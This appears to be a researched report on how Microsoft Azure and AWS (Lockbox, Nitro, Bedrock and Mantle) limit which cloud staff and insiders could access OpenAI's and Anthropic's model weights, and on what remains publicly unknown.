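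Directions on Microsoft (2026) lists Azure OpenAI among the services that Lockbox covers, and notes that an administrator has to switch it on for the customer's whole organisation. In the Microsoft-run service, Lockbox protects prompts and uploaded files but not OpenAI's weights, because requests are approved by someone at the customer, which has no say over repairs to the shared model.

Lockbox could protect weights on the machines that OpenAI rents, because it also covers Azure's storage and virtual machines (shares of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer). As the customer, OpenAI would approve or reject requests for access, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI has switched Lockbox on.

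Lockbox also has exceptions. Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval when it must act urgently in an outage or security incident, when a government demands data, or when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, for instance while recording network traffic to find a fault. Microsoft says emergency access is rare and seldom involves customer data. It also cites outside audits of its controls on access to customer data. These are better evidence than its own description, but they don't necessarily examine access to a model's weights.

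### Microsoft employees who read prompts

Microsoft employees can read some of the text customers send to OpenAI's models. Software looks for signs of abuse, such as repeated requests for banned material, and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. By default another AI model reviews the sample, and people also review some cases.

The human reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees. They retrieve text by individual request ID, use secure workstations and need temporary approval from a team manager. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must be located there too. Microsoft exempts some customers from human review and the accompanying storage of prompts.

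These rules protect only prompts and answers. A Microsoft employee authorised to review customers' text doesn't need access to the weights, so they could read a confidential question without being able to copy the model. An engineer who maintains the model might have access to the weights but not to customers' text.

Microsoft says on its privacy page that only the customer can use a model fine-tuned on that customer's own examples, and that it encrypts the model at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". This is the closest the page comes to a promise about weights. Microsoft makes no similar promise to OpenAI there about the original model, but the page is written for customers.

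### A limit on access to weights, for Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), its policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, restricts which employees may reach the weights of a model rated "high" risk. A model might receive that rating if, for example, it gave meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Microsoft would encrypt the model's weights, limit access to its core research, safety and security teams, and test whether simulated attackers could steal the weights. These measures aim to protect the model against insiders and most cybercrime groups.

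But the framework governs Microsoft's own development of frontier models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations. Hosting an OpenAI model unchanged would not bring it under the framework, and neither would the much lighter training usually used to adapt a model to a product.

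Microsoft may follow similar rules for OpenAI's weights, either by choice or because its contract requires them, but no published text confirms this. The rules would need some changes to suit OpenAI, because they give core researchers access to the weights for building the model, and Microsoft's researchers are building competitors to OpenAI's models.

### What Azure staff and Copilot teams need

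Azure operations staff have the most control over the machines, and their work can also expose them to a developer's technology. The FTC staff found that developers met regularly with their hosts' technical teams to solve problems that were "blocking" them, though the published report doesn't identify the companies. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reports that building that kind of system required some Microsoft engineers to know intimately how OpenAI's algorithms worked. They could have known this without having a copy of any model.

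The teams that build Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, need much less access, because they can send requests to a hosted model, as Amazon's product engineers do with Claude. Engineers who maintain Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, face controls like those on Azure. Microsoft requires them to have a manager's approval for a role that matches their job and to connect from a secure workstation.

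Product teams may nevertheless work with a model before the public can. Semafor reported in 2024 that Microsoft often saw OpenAI's products long before their release, because the companies prepared them for sale together. If Microsoft planned to sell such a model on Azure on release day, its operations staff would have had to load the weights in advance, even if the Copilot teams only sent requests to the model.

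### Microsoft's own model builders

The third group is Microsoft's AI researchers, who have the most use for OpenAI's methods even though they are least needed to run its service. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead its new Microsoft AI division. That June, Semafor reported that he had been examining the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Suleyman, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

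According to the same sources, Microsoft had access to products OpenAI had launched but not to its most secret research. Semafor's report was about algorithms and did not establish that Suleyman or his researchers had the weights.

That October, The New York Times reported a more worrying episode. Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the companies had agreed on, according to the report as quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*. The companies therefore had rules for handling OpenAI's technology, but the systems in use allowed engineers to ignore them. It is unclear from the account whether "software" meant code, weights or both. The account also doesn't establish that the engineers wanted to steal anything, since they may have skipped the procedures to save time.

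The same newspaper's reporting, republished in Business Standard as *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (2024), said Suleyman's division was building consumer products on OpenAI's software while he also led the effort to replace OpenAI's services. An engineer in such a group could have a good reason to study OpenAI's technology for one project, and could then use that knowledge in a rival one.

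OpenAI didn't give Microsoft's researchers everything they asked for. In a video call in autumn 2024, Suleyman pressed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had made o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and was annoyed that they had not supplied the documentation. Holmes reports this in *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI. That’s Easier Said Than Done*, citing one person who was present and two Microsoft employees who heard about it afterwards. The model's weights would not have answered Suleyman's question, because weights result from training and don't record how the developer did it.

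These accounts are about two years old, and the companies have since rewritten their contract. Later coverage has been more about Microsoft's plans. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Suleyman was setting up a team to build superintelligence. Microsoft had also sought to extend its partnership with OpenAI through 2030 to keep its early access to OpenAI's best models and intellectual property.

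By June 2026 Microsoft was preparing to release a family of its own models, which Suleyman told Semafor matched the state of the art from a few months earlier. Microsoft therefore needs OpenAI's technology less, but it also employs more people who could make good use of it. None of this later coverage establishes whether Suleyman's researchers can open OpenAI's weights today.

### Claude on Microsoft's service

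Microsoft plays a smaller part in running Claude. In April 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's help forum that Claude models bought through Foundry still ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic (Sondre 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). Two months later, Anthropic began to offer some of them on Azure. Anthropic's manual now lists seven models with both options, and Azure is the default for those models.

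Anthropic runs both versions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation calls Anthropic the "independent data processor" for prompts and answers even on Azure. Anthropic's reviewers check requests flagged by its safety software, whereas Microsoft's employees review flagged requests to OpenAI's models.

With the Azure version, Microsoft's engineers maintain only the underlying machines, so Claude's weights are exposed to some of the same technicians and infrastructure engineers as OpenAI's. If Anthropic uses Azure as an ordinary customer does, Claude's weights also count as customer content, and Anthropic could use Lockbox to approve or reject requests for access. The companies have not said publicly whether the arrangement works this way.

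Microsoft's role in selling the version hosted on Anthropic gives its staff no access to the weights, though they may still maintain Azure machines that Anthropic rents.

### What is not public

Microsoft has not published how many employees could obtain access to a server that contains OpenAI's weights. Very few or none may have access at any moment, but many more may be able to request a suitable role and get approval. Microsoft has also not disclosed whether such a request needs a second person's approval or whether any role allows an engineer to export the weights.

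It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sees the logs of Microsoft staff's access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract might entitle it to the logs, regular summaries or notice after an incident. Without any of these, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to detect and report misuse by its own employees.

It is also not publicly known whether Microsoft keeps copies of OpenAI's weights outside the Azure service, such as on its researchers' computers. Microsoft's published controls mainly cover the systems that serve customers. A copy in a research environment might have stricter protection or hardly any, and the people with access to it would be those most able to use it.

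## What does Amazon's "no operator access" claim about its servers cover?

On Azure, a Microsoft engineer can get temporary access to a live server if the approval system grants it. Amazon says its own engineers can't get such access at all, because it built its servers without any way for staff to log in and look at what customers keep on them. If so, even the most senior AWS administrator could not copy a model's weights from a server that Anthropic or OpenAI rents.

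The claim is about the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath EC2, AWS's service for renting servers. Amazon launched Nitro in 2017, and according to AWS (2024), every EC2 machine introduced since the start of 2018 runs on it.

### How the Nitro System works

EC2 usually divides a large physical server into virtual machines, which AWS calls instances, and rents them to several customers. A program called the hypervisor divides the server. On a conventional server, the hypervisor runs on the same processors as the customers' programs, alongside software for storage, networking and administration. An administrator who logs in to make a repair can usually read the customers' memory.

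AWS moved most of this work to separate circuit boards called Nitro Cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes them as small computers with their own processors and firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. They usually sit in the same case as the main board, which runs customers' programs. Some handle network traffic and others storage, and they encrypt data as it passes through. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, which neither AWS's operators nor customers' programs can reach.

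A card called the Nitro Controller is the only gateway between the server and the systems AWS uses to manage it. When the server starts, the Controller checks its own firmware for changes. If it finds any, start-up stops and the server goes out of service. A security chip on the main board keeps the main processors from starting until the Controller has checked their firmware too.

The hypervisor does little more than start and stop instances, divide the memory and processors among them, and assign them devices such as accelerators. AWS left out network software, a general-purpose file system and a shell, the program through which an administrator normally types commands. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that there is also no equivalent of "root", the account that can do anything on an ordinary server.

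### One repair, step by step

If a server that Anthropic rents starts to report memory errors, the AWS engineer who deals with them can't log in to the server and has to use a fixed set of administrative commands.

These commands require a digital token. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review of Nitro by the security company NCC Group, describes how a separate service issues the token based on the engineer's identity and permissions. The token works only for particular machines and soon expires.

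The engineer's request goes through EC2's management systems to the server's Nitro Controller, which checks that the request is genuine and permitted, and logs it. If the request is to stop Anthropic's instance, the Controller passes it to the hypervisor over a private channel inside the server. The hypervisor stops the instance and returns a result.

According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller and the hypervisor only respond to commands and never initiate communication. The Controller doesn't even send out its own logs; the management systems collect them at intervals. If the Controller or the hypervisor tried to initiate communication, AWS would treat it as a sign of faulty firmware or a break-in.

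The engineer could therefore stop the instance and presumably take the server out of use. AWS hasn't published the full list of commands, but according to Redford and Kuan, none of them lets an engineer run a program of their choice, install a special patch on one server, or move a customer's data somewhere readable. There is no emergency override either, whereas Microsoft's Lockbox has an exception for outages. AWS also limits how many servers one person's commands can affect. Redford and Kuan say the harm from a malicious administrator would be comparable to that from a minor hardware failure. The administrator might interrupt Claude for some customers but wouldn't get the weights.

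The design makes some repairs harder. AWS acknowledges that in rare cases its engineers can't diagnose a subtle fault on the live server. If the customer asks, the engineers then work with them to reproduce the fault on debugging hardware outside production. Engineers can presumably see much more on that hardware, so a developer would be wise not to load its real weights there.

### The claim and the contract

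AWS states that no person or system can log in to the physical servers that run on Nitro, read the memory of EC2 instances, or reach customer data on encrypted storage, either in the server or elsewhere on the network. The claim includes operators "with the highest privileges", since AWS built the restrictions into the system and says no operator can bypass them.

The claim about storage applies only to encrypted storage. Redford and Kuan point out that AWS still lets customers choose unencrypted volumes. A developer that put its weights on one would lose this part of the protection.

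Section 96 of the AWS Service Terms, the standard conditions for AWS's customers, contains a shorter version of the claim. In the edition of 11 May 2026, AWS promises that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content on AWS Nitro System EC2 instances". It adds that they have no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" that content, on the instance or on an encrypted volume attached to it. AWS also says that it always authenticates, authorises and logs administrative commands. According to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS added the clause when it announced NCC Group's findings.

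The clause gives a customer grounds for a legal claim if an AWS employee gets access. It has no exceptions, unlike AWS's general promise for all its services that staff will not access customer data remotely.

"Your Content" broadly means what a customer puts on AWS, so it should include weights that Anthropic loads onto a rented instance. Elsewhere in the terms, AWS promises not to use this content to compete with the customer's products, which matters to Anthropic and OpenAI because Amazon trains rival models. But large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and Anthropic blacked out much of its agreement with AWS, so the public doesn't know whether the standard terms apply unchanged to the machines it rents.

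### NCC Group's review

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in late 2022 and presumably paid for the review. NCC Group did the work in the first quarter of 2023 and published its report that May (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The reviewers interviewed several of Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead developer, and looked at material that AWS showed them over screen share. They also read AWS's internal design documents on an AWS system, without taking copies.

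Redford and Kuan assessed seven claims. Four concern what staff can reach:

- Staff cannot log in to the physical server.
- Administrative commands cannot reach customer content.
- Staff cannot reach content in an instance's storage or on encrypted volumes.
- Staff cannot reach encrypted data that crosses the network.

AWS also says that administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation, and that it always logs their use. Finally, it says the servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised distribution service, so no employee can install code on them directly.

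The reviewers concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven claims. They also found no second route into the servers and no AWS employees, apart from system administrators, who could use the commands.

But NCC Group reviewed only the design. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built any component. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, EC2's wider management systems and physical security. NCC Group did not guarantee that AWS's information was accurate or that the real servers matched the design. The review would probably have missed a programming error in the hypervisor that let someone read an instance's memory.

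The review is fairly good evidence that AWS designed its servers to keep staff out, because the reviewers questioned the people who built them and read confidential documents. It is much weaker evidence that the software has no flaws, and it describes the system as it was in early 2023.

NCC Group's review also seems to be the only outside check that AWS cites. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president, lists four items under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims": NCC Group's review, two of AWS's own white papers and the AWS Service Terms.

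### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since tried to rule out programming errors in the most sensitive part of the hypervisor. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls access to customers' memory. AWS put it into general use in June 2026.

The older hypervisor keeps instances separate itself and also handles device drivers and other tasks. On the new machines, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor still decides when to create an instance and which resources to give it. But it can no longer access a customer's data directly, and must send requests to the isolation engine, which checks each one first.

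The engine is small enough for AWS to prove mathematically that it behaves correctly, which is called formal verification. Unlike testing, which checks a program in particular situations, a proof covers every situation the mathematical model allows. Chong, Dockins and colleagues wrote about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each logical step.

In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi groups the results into four properties. The first is confidentiality and integrity, which means nobody without authorisation can read or change an instance's private data. The second is functional correctness, which means each operation does exactly what its specification requires. The third is the absence of runtime errors, which could crash the engine. The fourth is memory safety, which means the engine never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.

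Confidentiality matters most for weights, and AWS defined it precisely using an idea from computer science called noninterference. For example, two servers might be identical except that one has Claude's weights in an instance's memory and the other has random numbers in the same place. If an observer outside the instance can't tell the servers apart before the engine performs an operation, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart afterwards. The proof would fail if the operation changed anything visible in a way that depended on the weights, except for information that the design deliberately lets out.

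The proofs assume that the processor works correctly and that the compiler correctly turns the engine's source code into instructions for the processor. They don't cover the whole engine yet. Chong and colleagues have verified the core operations for managing instances and several related functions, but not the management of PCI devices. PCI is the type of connection that links Nitro Cards, and usually accelerators, to the main board.

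The engine runs only on machines with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor, and the M9g and M9gd were the first types to use it. It is unconfirmed whether any of the accelerator machines that run leading AI models use the engine. For now, the proofs are strong evidence about one part of AWS's newest servers, but those servers probably don't hold Claude's weights.

Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Customers would still have to trust AWS to run the inspected code on its servers.

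### Machines with GPUs and Trainium chips

AWS explicitly extends its basic claim to accelerators. In April 2024, it stated that no Amazon employee has a way to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU (AWSInsider, 2024). The statement covered Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and four families of GPU machines. AWS also listed model weights among the data that the infrastructure operator must be unable to access. AWS says newer machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also run on Nitro.

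The claim should therefore cover the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses for Claude, as long as Anthropic rents them as EC2 instances. But less evidence supports the claim for these chips than for ordinary servers. NCC Group finished its review a year before the statement, and none of the seven claims it assessed mentions accelerators.

A large model needs many accelerators, which constantly exchange data. In 2024 Amazon named protecting this communication as one of its three principles for secure AI infrastructure, but said that a planned extension of Nitro's encryption would achieve it. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro's milestones does not include that extension, so it is unclear whether AWS has completed it.

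### Physical access

The engineer in the earlier example worked remotely, but someone also has to enter the building to replace broken parts. NCC Group didn't assess what that person could do.

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras and intrusion alarms. Authorised staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data-centre floor. AWS lets in only employees and contractors with a business reason to be there, and it logs and audits its employees' visits. Storage devices that have held customer data stay under AWS's control until it has securely decommissioned them.

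Nitro's encryption protects stolen disks, as Azure's does. AWS also encrypts the memory of instances on its more recent processors, beginning with Graviton2, AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake, which makes it harder to read data by tapping the memory. This encryption covers the main processor's memory, but weights in use are mostly in the accelerators' own memory. That memory would be difficult to tap, because in large accelerators it is generally in the same package as the chip. AWS's published descriptions don't establish how well Nitro would withstand a skilled attacker with the right equipment.

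Some of AWS's promises seem to depend on its control of physical security. Its terms for Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in a customer's own building, withdraw any commitment that relies on that control. The terms don't list those commitments, so the Nitro clause may or may not be one of them. Customers can't inspect the servers in AWS's buildings, because they waive any right of physical access when they use EC2.

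### A rogue employee and a decision by the company

Amazon writes nearly all the software that enforces these limits. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought in 2015, designs the Nitro Cards, and other AWS teams write the firmware. This software determines what administrators can do on a server, so the programmers who write it have a different opportunity to gain access, by changing what it allows.

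A single malicious programmer would have trouble getting harmful code onto the servers. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member or stakeholder and an experienced EC2 engineer review every change, and the separate AWS Security team also reviews significant ones. Nobody can skip the automated tests. New software needs a digital signature to run on the servers, and only AWS's automated release system can use the signing key. That system logs every signature, and AWS installs the software in stages while watching for problems.

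A programmer who wanted to copy weights would therefore have to disguise the code well enough to fool several reviewers and pass the tests. Redford and Kuan concluded that the process gave even a malicious Nitro developer no opportunity to add unauthorised functions. They relied on AWS's description of the process and didn't try to get malicious code through it. Reviewers sometimes miss well-hidden flaws, but the review process is still a much bigger obstacle than a rule against looking at customers' files.

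These safeguards would not stop Amazon as a company. Amazon employs the reviewers, runs the release system and controls the signing key. If management wanted the hypervisor to be able to copy an instance's memory, engineers could write the new version, reviewers could approve it and the release system could sign it. The servers would accept it, because a valid signature shows only that the software came from Amazon's release system, not what it does.

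Customers also might not notice if AWS installed a hypervisor that copied memory. AWS can replace a running hypervisor, for example to fix a security flaw quickly, while instances keep working with almost no effect on their performance. Graviton5 machines have the extra barrier of the isolation engine, but Amazon writes and installs that too.

Redford and Kuan argue that AWS has no reason to give its staff access to customer data and that doing so would go against its business goals. This argument is persuasive for a bank's records, but less so for the weights of a model that competes with Amazon's own. But Amazon would be taking a large risk for a copy of the weights that would soon be out of date. It would break its own contract terms, many employees would have to know, and discovery could drive away customers across its cloud business. These commercial risks would matter less if a government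 ordered Amazon to make such a change and forbade it to tell the customer. Nitro's design makes theft by a single employee very hard, but a developer has to rely on Amazon's interests, its contract and the law for protection against the company itself.

### Who the claim protects

AWS explains confidential computing mainly as protecting a customer's code and data from the cloud operator. On EC2, the customer is whoever rents the instance. Nitro doesn't restrict what the customer's own staff can do there, and the customer can give other people access. If Anthropic gave an Amazon chip engineer an account to make Claude run faster on Trainium, that engineer might be able to open the weights without breaching Nitro.

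When Anthropic rents EC2 instances to train or run Claude, Anthropic is the tenant, and the claim covers access to its weights by Amazon's staff. On Bedrock, models run in an account that belongs to Bedrock and that the models' developers can't enter, according to HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Amazon is the tenant there. Nitro can therefore keep EC2's administrators out of the instances that hold Claude's weights, but Amazon needs other safeguards to keep out the Bedrock engineers who control the account.

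## Who can reach Anthropic's weights inside Amazon Bedrock?

Anthropic has to give Amazon a copy of Claude's weights before Amazon can run Claude on Bedrock. Amazon runs that copy in its own AWS account. An AWS account contains servers, storage and encryption keys, and its owner sets the rules on who may use them.

### How a model gets into Bedrock

AWS has described the handover of models differently over the years. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* (2024), each developer uploaded its models to its own "escrow account", and a separate Bedrock account had permission to use them. The escrow accounts had no permission to access Bedrock's accounts, so a developer couldn't use one to see customers' prompts.

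According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock has a dedicated account for each model developer, and developers can't enter these accounts. AWS now calls them "model deployment accounts". An article on AWS Community, a site for technical guides to Amazon's cloud, says the Bedrock service team owns and operates them.

According to AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock*, the only thing a developer can do is write its model's files into a storage area. The model then goes into the deployment account. Poolside, another developer whose models run on Bedrock, says Bedrock encrypts the files on disk there.

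The account where Amazon runs Claude must contain the weights. It must also contain either Anthropic's inference code or enough detail about Claude's architecture for Amazon to write its own. It is unconfirmed who controls the key that decrypts the weights, but Amazon's systems must at least be able to use it whenever a server starts, because Anthropic can't enter the account.

Separate accounts limit the damage one person can do. A Bedrock employee with permission to work in OpenAI's deployment account doesn't automatically have access to Anthropic's. But the same Amazon team owns both accounts and can change their permissions.

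### What the Nitro claim leaves open

Keeping developers out of these accounts protects customers, since Anthropic can't read what they ask Claude. But Anthropic also can't check the accounts to see which Amazon employees have opened its weights. Amazon could send Anthropic its access logs or let an auditor inspect the accounts, but whether it does either is unconfirmed.

The Nitro System doesn't restrict the tenant, which on Bedrock is Amazon's own Bedrock team. A Bedrock engineer with full control of the deployment account could in principle start a new server there, load the weights and copy them elsewhere. This wouldn't breach Nitro, because the engineer would be using the account as any EC2 customer can use their own.

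Amazon's ordinary rules for Bedrock make such a theft harder. According to the Amazon post on Bedrock's security that HKU SPACE republished, AWS gives its operators access only to the systems they need for a task, and only while they need it. It also logs and audits any access to systems that store or process customer data, and monitors that access for anomalies. These rules should cover the servers that run Claude, because those servers process customers' prompts. But like Microsoft's similar rules for Azure, they still let in an engineer with a good enough reason.

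Outside assessors have probably checked some of these rules. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services that requires an independent assessment. But those assessors mainly check whether government data is safe, so their approval is only weak evidence that Claude's weights are secure.

### How Mantle works

In December 2025 AWS announced a stricter design called Mantle. AWS (2026) describes it as a distributed inference engine, meaning software that runs models across many machines. Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, explains its security in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the post that HKU SPACE republished. On its own site, AWS says the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data".

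Engineers cannot log in to Mantle's servers to look at the running programs, as they would at an ordinary online service. AWS has left out SSH, the standard tool for typing commands on a distant computer, and its own equivalent, Session Manager. It has also left out serial consoles, which engineers use to connect to a machine that won't start properly. If Claude started to return garbled text from some of the servers, an engineer would have to rely on automation and a restricted set of commands to investigate.

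If the repair needs new code, AWS must sign the update and Mantle must verify the signature before the update goes into service. Permission to deploy software therefore isn't enough for an engineer to put a private program on a server.

Mantle also uses attestation. The Nitro System gives each virtual machine a security device called NitroTPM, which records measurements of the software as the machine starts. A measurement is a short number calculated from the software's code, and even a small change to the code changes the number. The device signs the measurements so that another system can compare them with those of the approved software. If an engineer started a server with a login tool added, its measurements wouldn't match.

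AWS uses these signed measurements for the parts of Mantle that handle weights and process prompts. Liguori doesn't explain what happens when the measurements are wrong. If the server needs the right measurements to get the key to Claude's weights, an altered server would receive only encrypted files. If a mismatch only sends an alert to Amazon's security team, the engineer might have time to copy the weights before anyone reacted.

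Liguori's description is also about servers, but the weights are stored as files before any server loads them. Someone with permission to copy those files and use the key wouldn't need to log in to Mantle. Amazon may have strict controls on the files, but the published design doesn't include them.

Mantle improves on temporary access because it removes the usual tools for getting into a running server. But the evidence for Mantle is weaker than the evidence for Nitro. NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023, more than two years before AWS announced Mantle, and Liguori cites no outside review of Mantle.

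### What AWS promises about weights

Most of AWS's statements about Mantle are promises to the customers who send prompts. Liguori writes that no AWS operator can access "any customer data, such as inference prompts or completions" (the model's answers). He later adds that no operator from AWS, the customer or the developer can access customer data at any point in the process. Anthropic is a supplier on Bedrock, so Claude's weights aren't customer data in the usual sense.

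Some of the design protects weights anyway. Liguori says no operator can sign in to the underlying computers, which applies to everything on them. The rule on signed software protects weights as much as prompts. He mentions weights only in his sentence on attestation, where he describes a security measure but doesn't promise that Amazon's staff can't access the weights.

The most direct promise is in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, where chief information security officer Amy Herzog writes that Mantle launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". She doesn't say what the protection is or whom it keeps out. The Nitro clause in AWS's terms is much more specific.

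Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* uses Amazon's phrase "zero operator access" in a different sense, to mean that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure. That reassures a bank that doesn't want Anthropic to see its documents, but it doesn't cover Amazon's staff.

Even for prompts, "zero" has exceptions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that software can check it for abuse, and AWS employees may read what the software flags. Some large customers are exempt from this storage until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic and mentions only automated checks. Amazon doesn't share the stored text with the models' developers.

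These reviewers read text and don't need the weights. But the exception shows that Amazon can authorise its staff to see material on a service it describes as having zero operator access. Amazon told customers about this exception because the text belongs to them. If it made a similar exception for weights, it would have to tell only Anthropic, if anyone, and the public might never hear of it.

Amazon's general policy on dangerous models, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, doesn't seem to cover Claude, because its protocols are for "frontier models developed by Amazon".

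### Which Claude models run on Mantle

AWS customers can reach Claude through three kinds of endpoint, or web address. These are the Mantle endpoint, the older Bedrock endpoint (bedrock-runtime), and the endpoint for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates.

The endpoint doesn't always show which system runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists five models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, that customers can also call through bedrock-runtime. Those requests go to the same infrastructure as requests to the Mantle endpoint.

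| Product | Claude models | Who runs the inference software | On Mantle? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Mantle endpoint | Fable 5 and 5.1; Mythos 5 and 5.1; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 | Amazon | Yes | Anthropic, AWS |
| Bedrock, bedrock-runtime endpoint only | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Amazon | Unconfirmed | Anthropic |
| Bedrock, bedrock-runtime endpoint only | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and some older models | Amazon | Probably not | Anthropic |
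| Claude Platform on AWS | New models from the day of release | Anthropic | No | Anthropic |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 matter most because they share the weights of Anthropic's strongest public model. They probably run on Mantle too, since Amazon put Opus 4.7 and ten later Claude models on it and would have little reason to go back to an older system for the most valuable one. The bedrock-runtime endpoint doesn't suggest an outdated system, because AWS recommends it for new applications. But if Fable 5.2 runs on something older, Mantle's ban on logging in may not apply to it, and Amazon would have to rely on its ordinary access rules to protect the weights.

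Haiku 4.5 is available through both endpoints, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the models whose bedrock-runtime requests go to Mantle's infrastructure. Amazon may therefore have its weights on two systems. Mantle's controls wouldn't protect a copy on the other system, and a thief inside Amazon would target the copy with weaker controls.

### When Anthropic rents the machines

Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's machines. If it rents them as EC2 instances, it is the tenant, so the Nitro claim covers its weights and the Bedrock team has no role. In that case, Anthropic's employees decide who can log in, which software runs and who gets the keys.

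A long training run regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't waste weeks of work. AWS limits its claim to encrypted storage, so Anthropic would need to encrypt every checkpoint for the claim to cover them all.

The training machines also contain material that Bedrock doesn't need, such as training code and Anthropic's unreleased models. A thief who took these would learn more about how to build the next Claude than one who took the finished weights from Bedrock. If AWS's description of Nitro is right, this material is where Amazon's staff have the least access.

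That protection changes when Anthropic sends a finished model to Bedrock, where Amazon is the tenant. It stays the same with Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic operates the software there. But a customer who moved from Bedrock to Claude Platform would not make the weights any safer, since Amazon would still have a copy in Bedrock to serve other customers.

### The people who could still matter

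Two Amazon job advertisements, reposted by the recruitment site AbilityLinks, give some idea of who works on Mantle. One is for engineers who run the service day to day, including monitoring it and responding to incidents. On a conventional service, they would be the most likely people to see the weights by accident. Mantle's design mainly restricts this group, because they cannot log in to a server during an outage.

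They also build and operate the services that bring new models into Bedrock. If this process is fully automatic, nobody has to open Anthropic's files. But the software that prepares a model for Amazon's engine may have to read every weight, and a programmer who could change that software unnoticed could make it save a second copy. It is not publicly known how many people can change the software, or whether anyone handles the files by hand when the automation fails.

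The same engineers work with applied scientists and machine-learning engineers to adapt Mantle to new model designs and make models run faster on its accelerators. This work can require detailed knowledge of Claude's architecture. It doesn't always require the weights, because engineers can measure a model's speed with random numbers in their place. They need the real model to check that its answers are still correct, but they can send it test questions without being able to copy it.

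The second advertisement is for a more senior engineer who would help design the whole inference engine, including the process for adding models, according to AbilityLinks. That engineer would help decide what everyone else can do, even if they never work on a server directly. The engine's designers are also the people most likely to know about any weakness in its design.

Whoever administers the deployment account is in a stronger position than any of them, because an administrator might be able to grant a colleague permission to read the stored weights or use the key. It is unconfirmed whether a second person must approve such a change. The only public information about these administrators is that they belong to the Bedrock service team.

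People who write, review and sign Mantle's code could get around the ban on logging in by changing the software. The advertised job includes code reviews, so Amazon has engineers check each other's work. AWS has published much more about how it reviews and signs Nitro's code than Mantle's. It may use the same process for both, but Liguori says only that every Mantle update needs a signature. He doesn't say who approves updates or what holds the signing key.

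Amazon's security testers have much less to do with the weights. Herzog writes that AWS's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their flaws, worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections against misuse. The team can test those protections by sending the model difficult requests, so its members need only an account, though perhaps one with access before the public release.

Finally, someone has to decide which measurements go on the list of approved software. If an Amazon employee added a weight-copying program's measurements to the list, a server running that program would pass attestation. Anthropic could prevent this only if it controlled the list, or if it kept the key to the weights and released it only to software it had inspected. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic does either on Bedrock.

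## Can confidential computing keep the host away from the weights?

If Anthropic kept the key to Claude's weights and released it only to servers running software it had inspected, an Amazon administrator could copy the encrypted files but couldn't read them. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible on machines that the developer doesn't control. The key goes only to a hardware-protected area of the server, often called an enclave, and only after attestation.

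Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. These confidential virtual machines work much like ordinary ones, so developers don't have to write special software for them.

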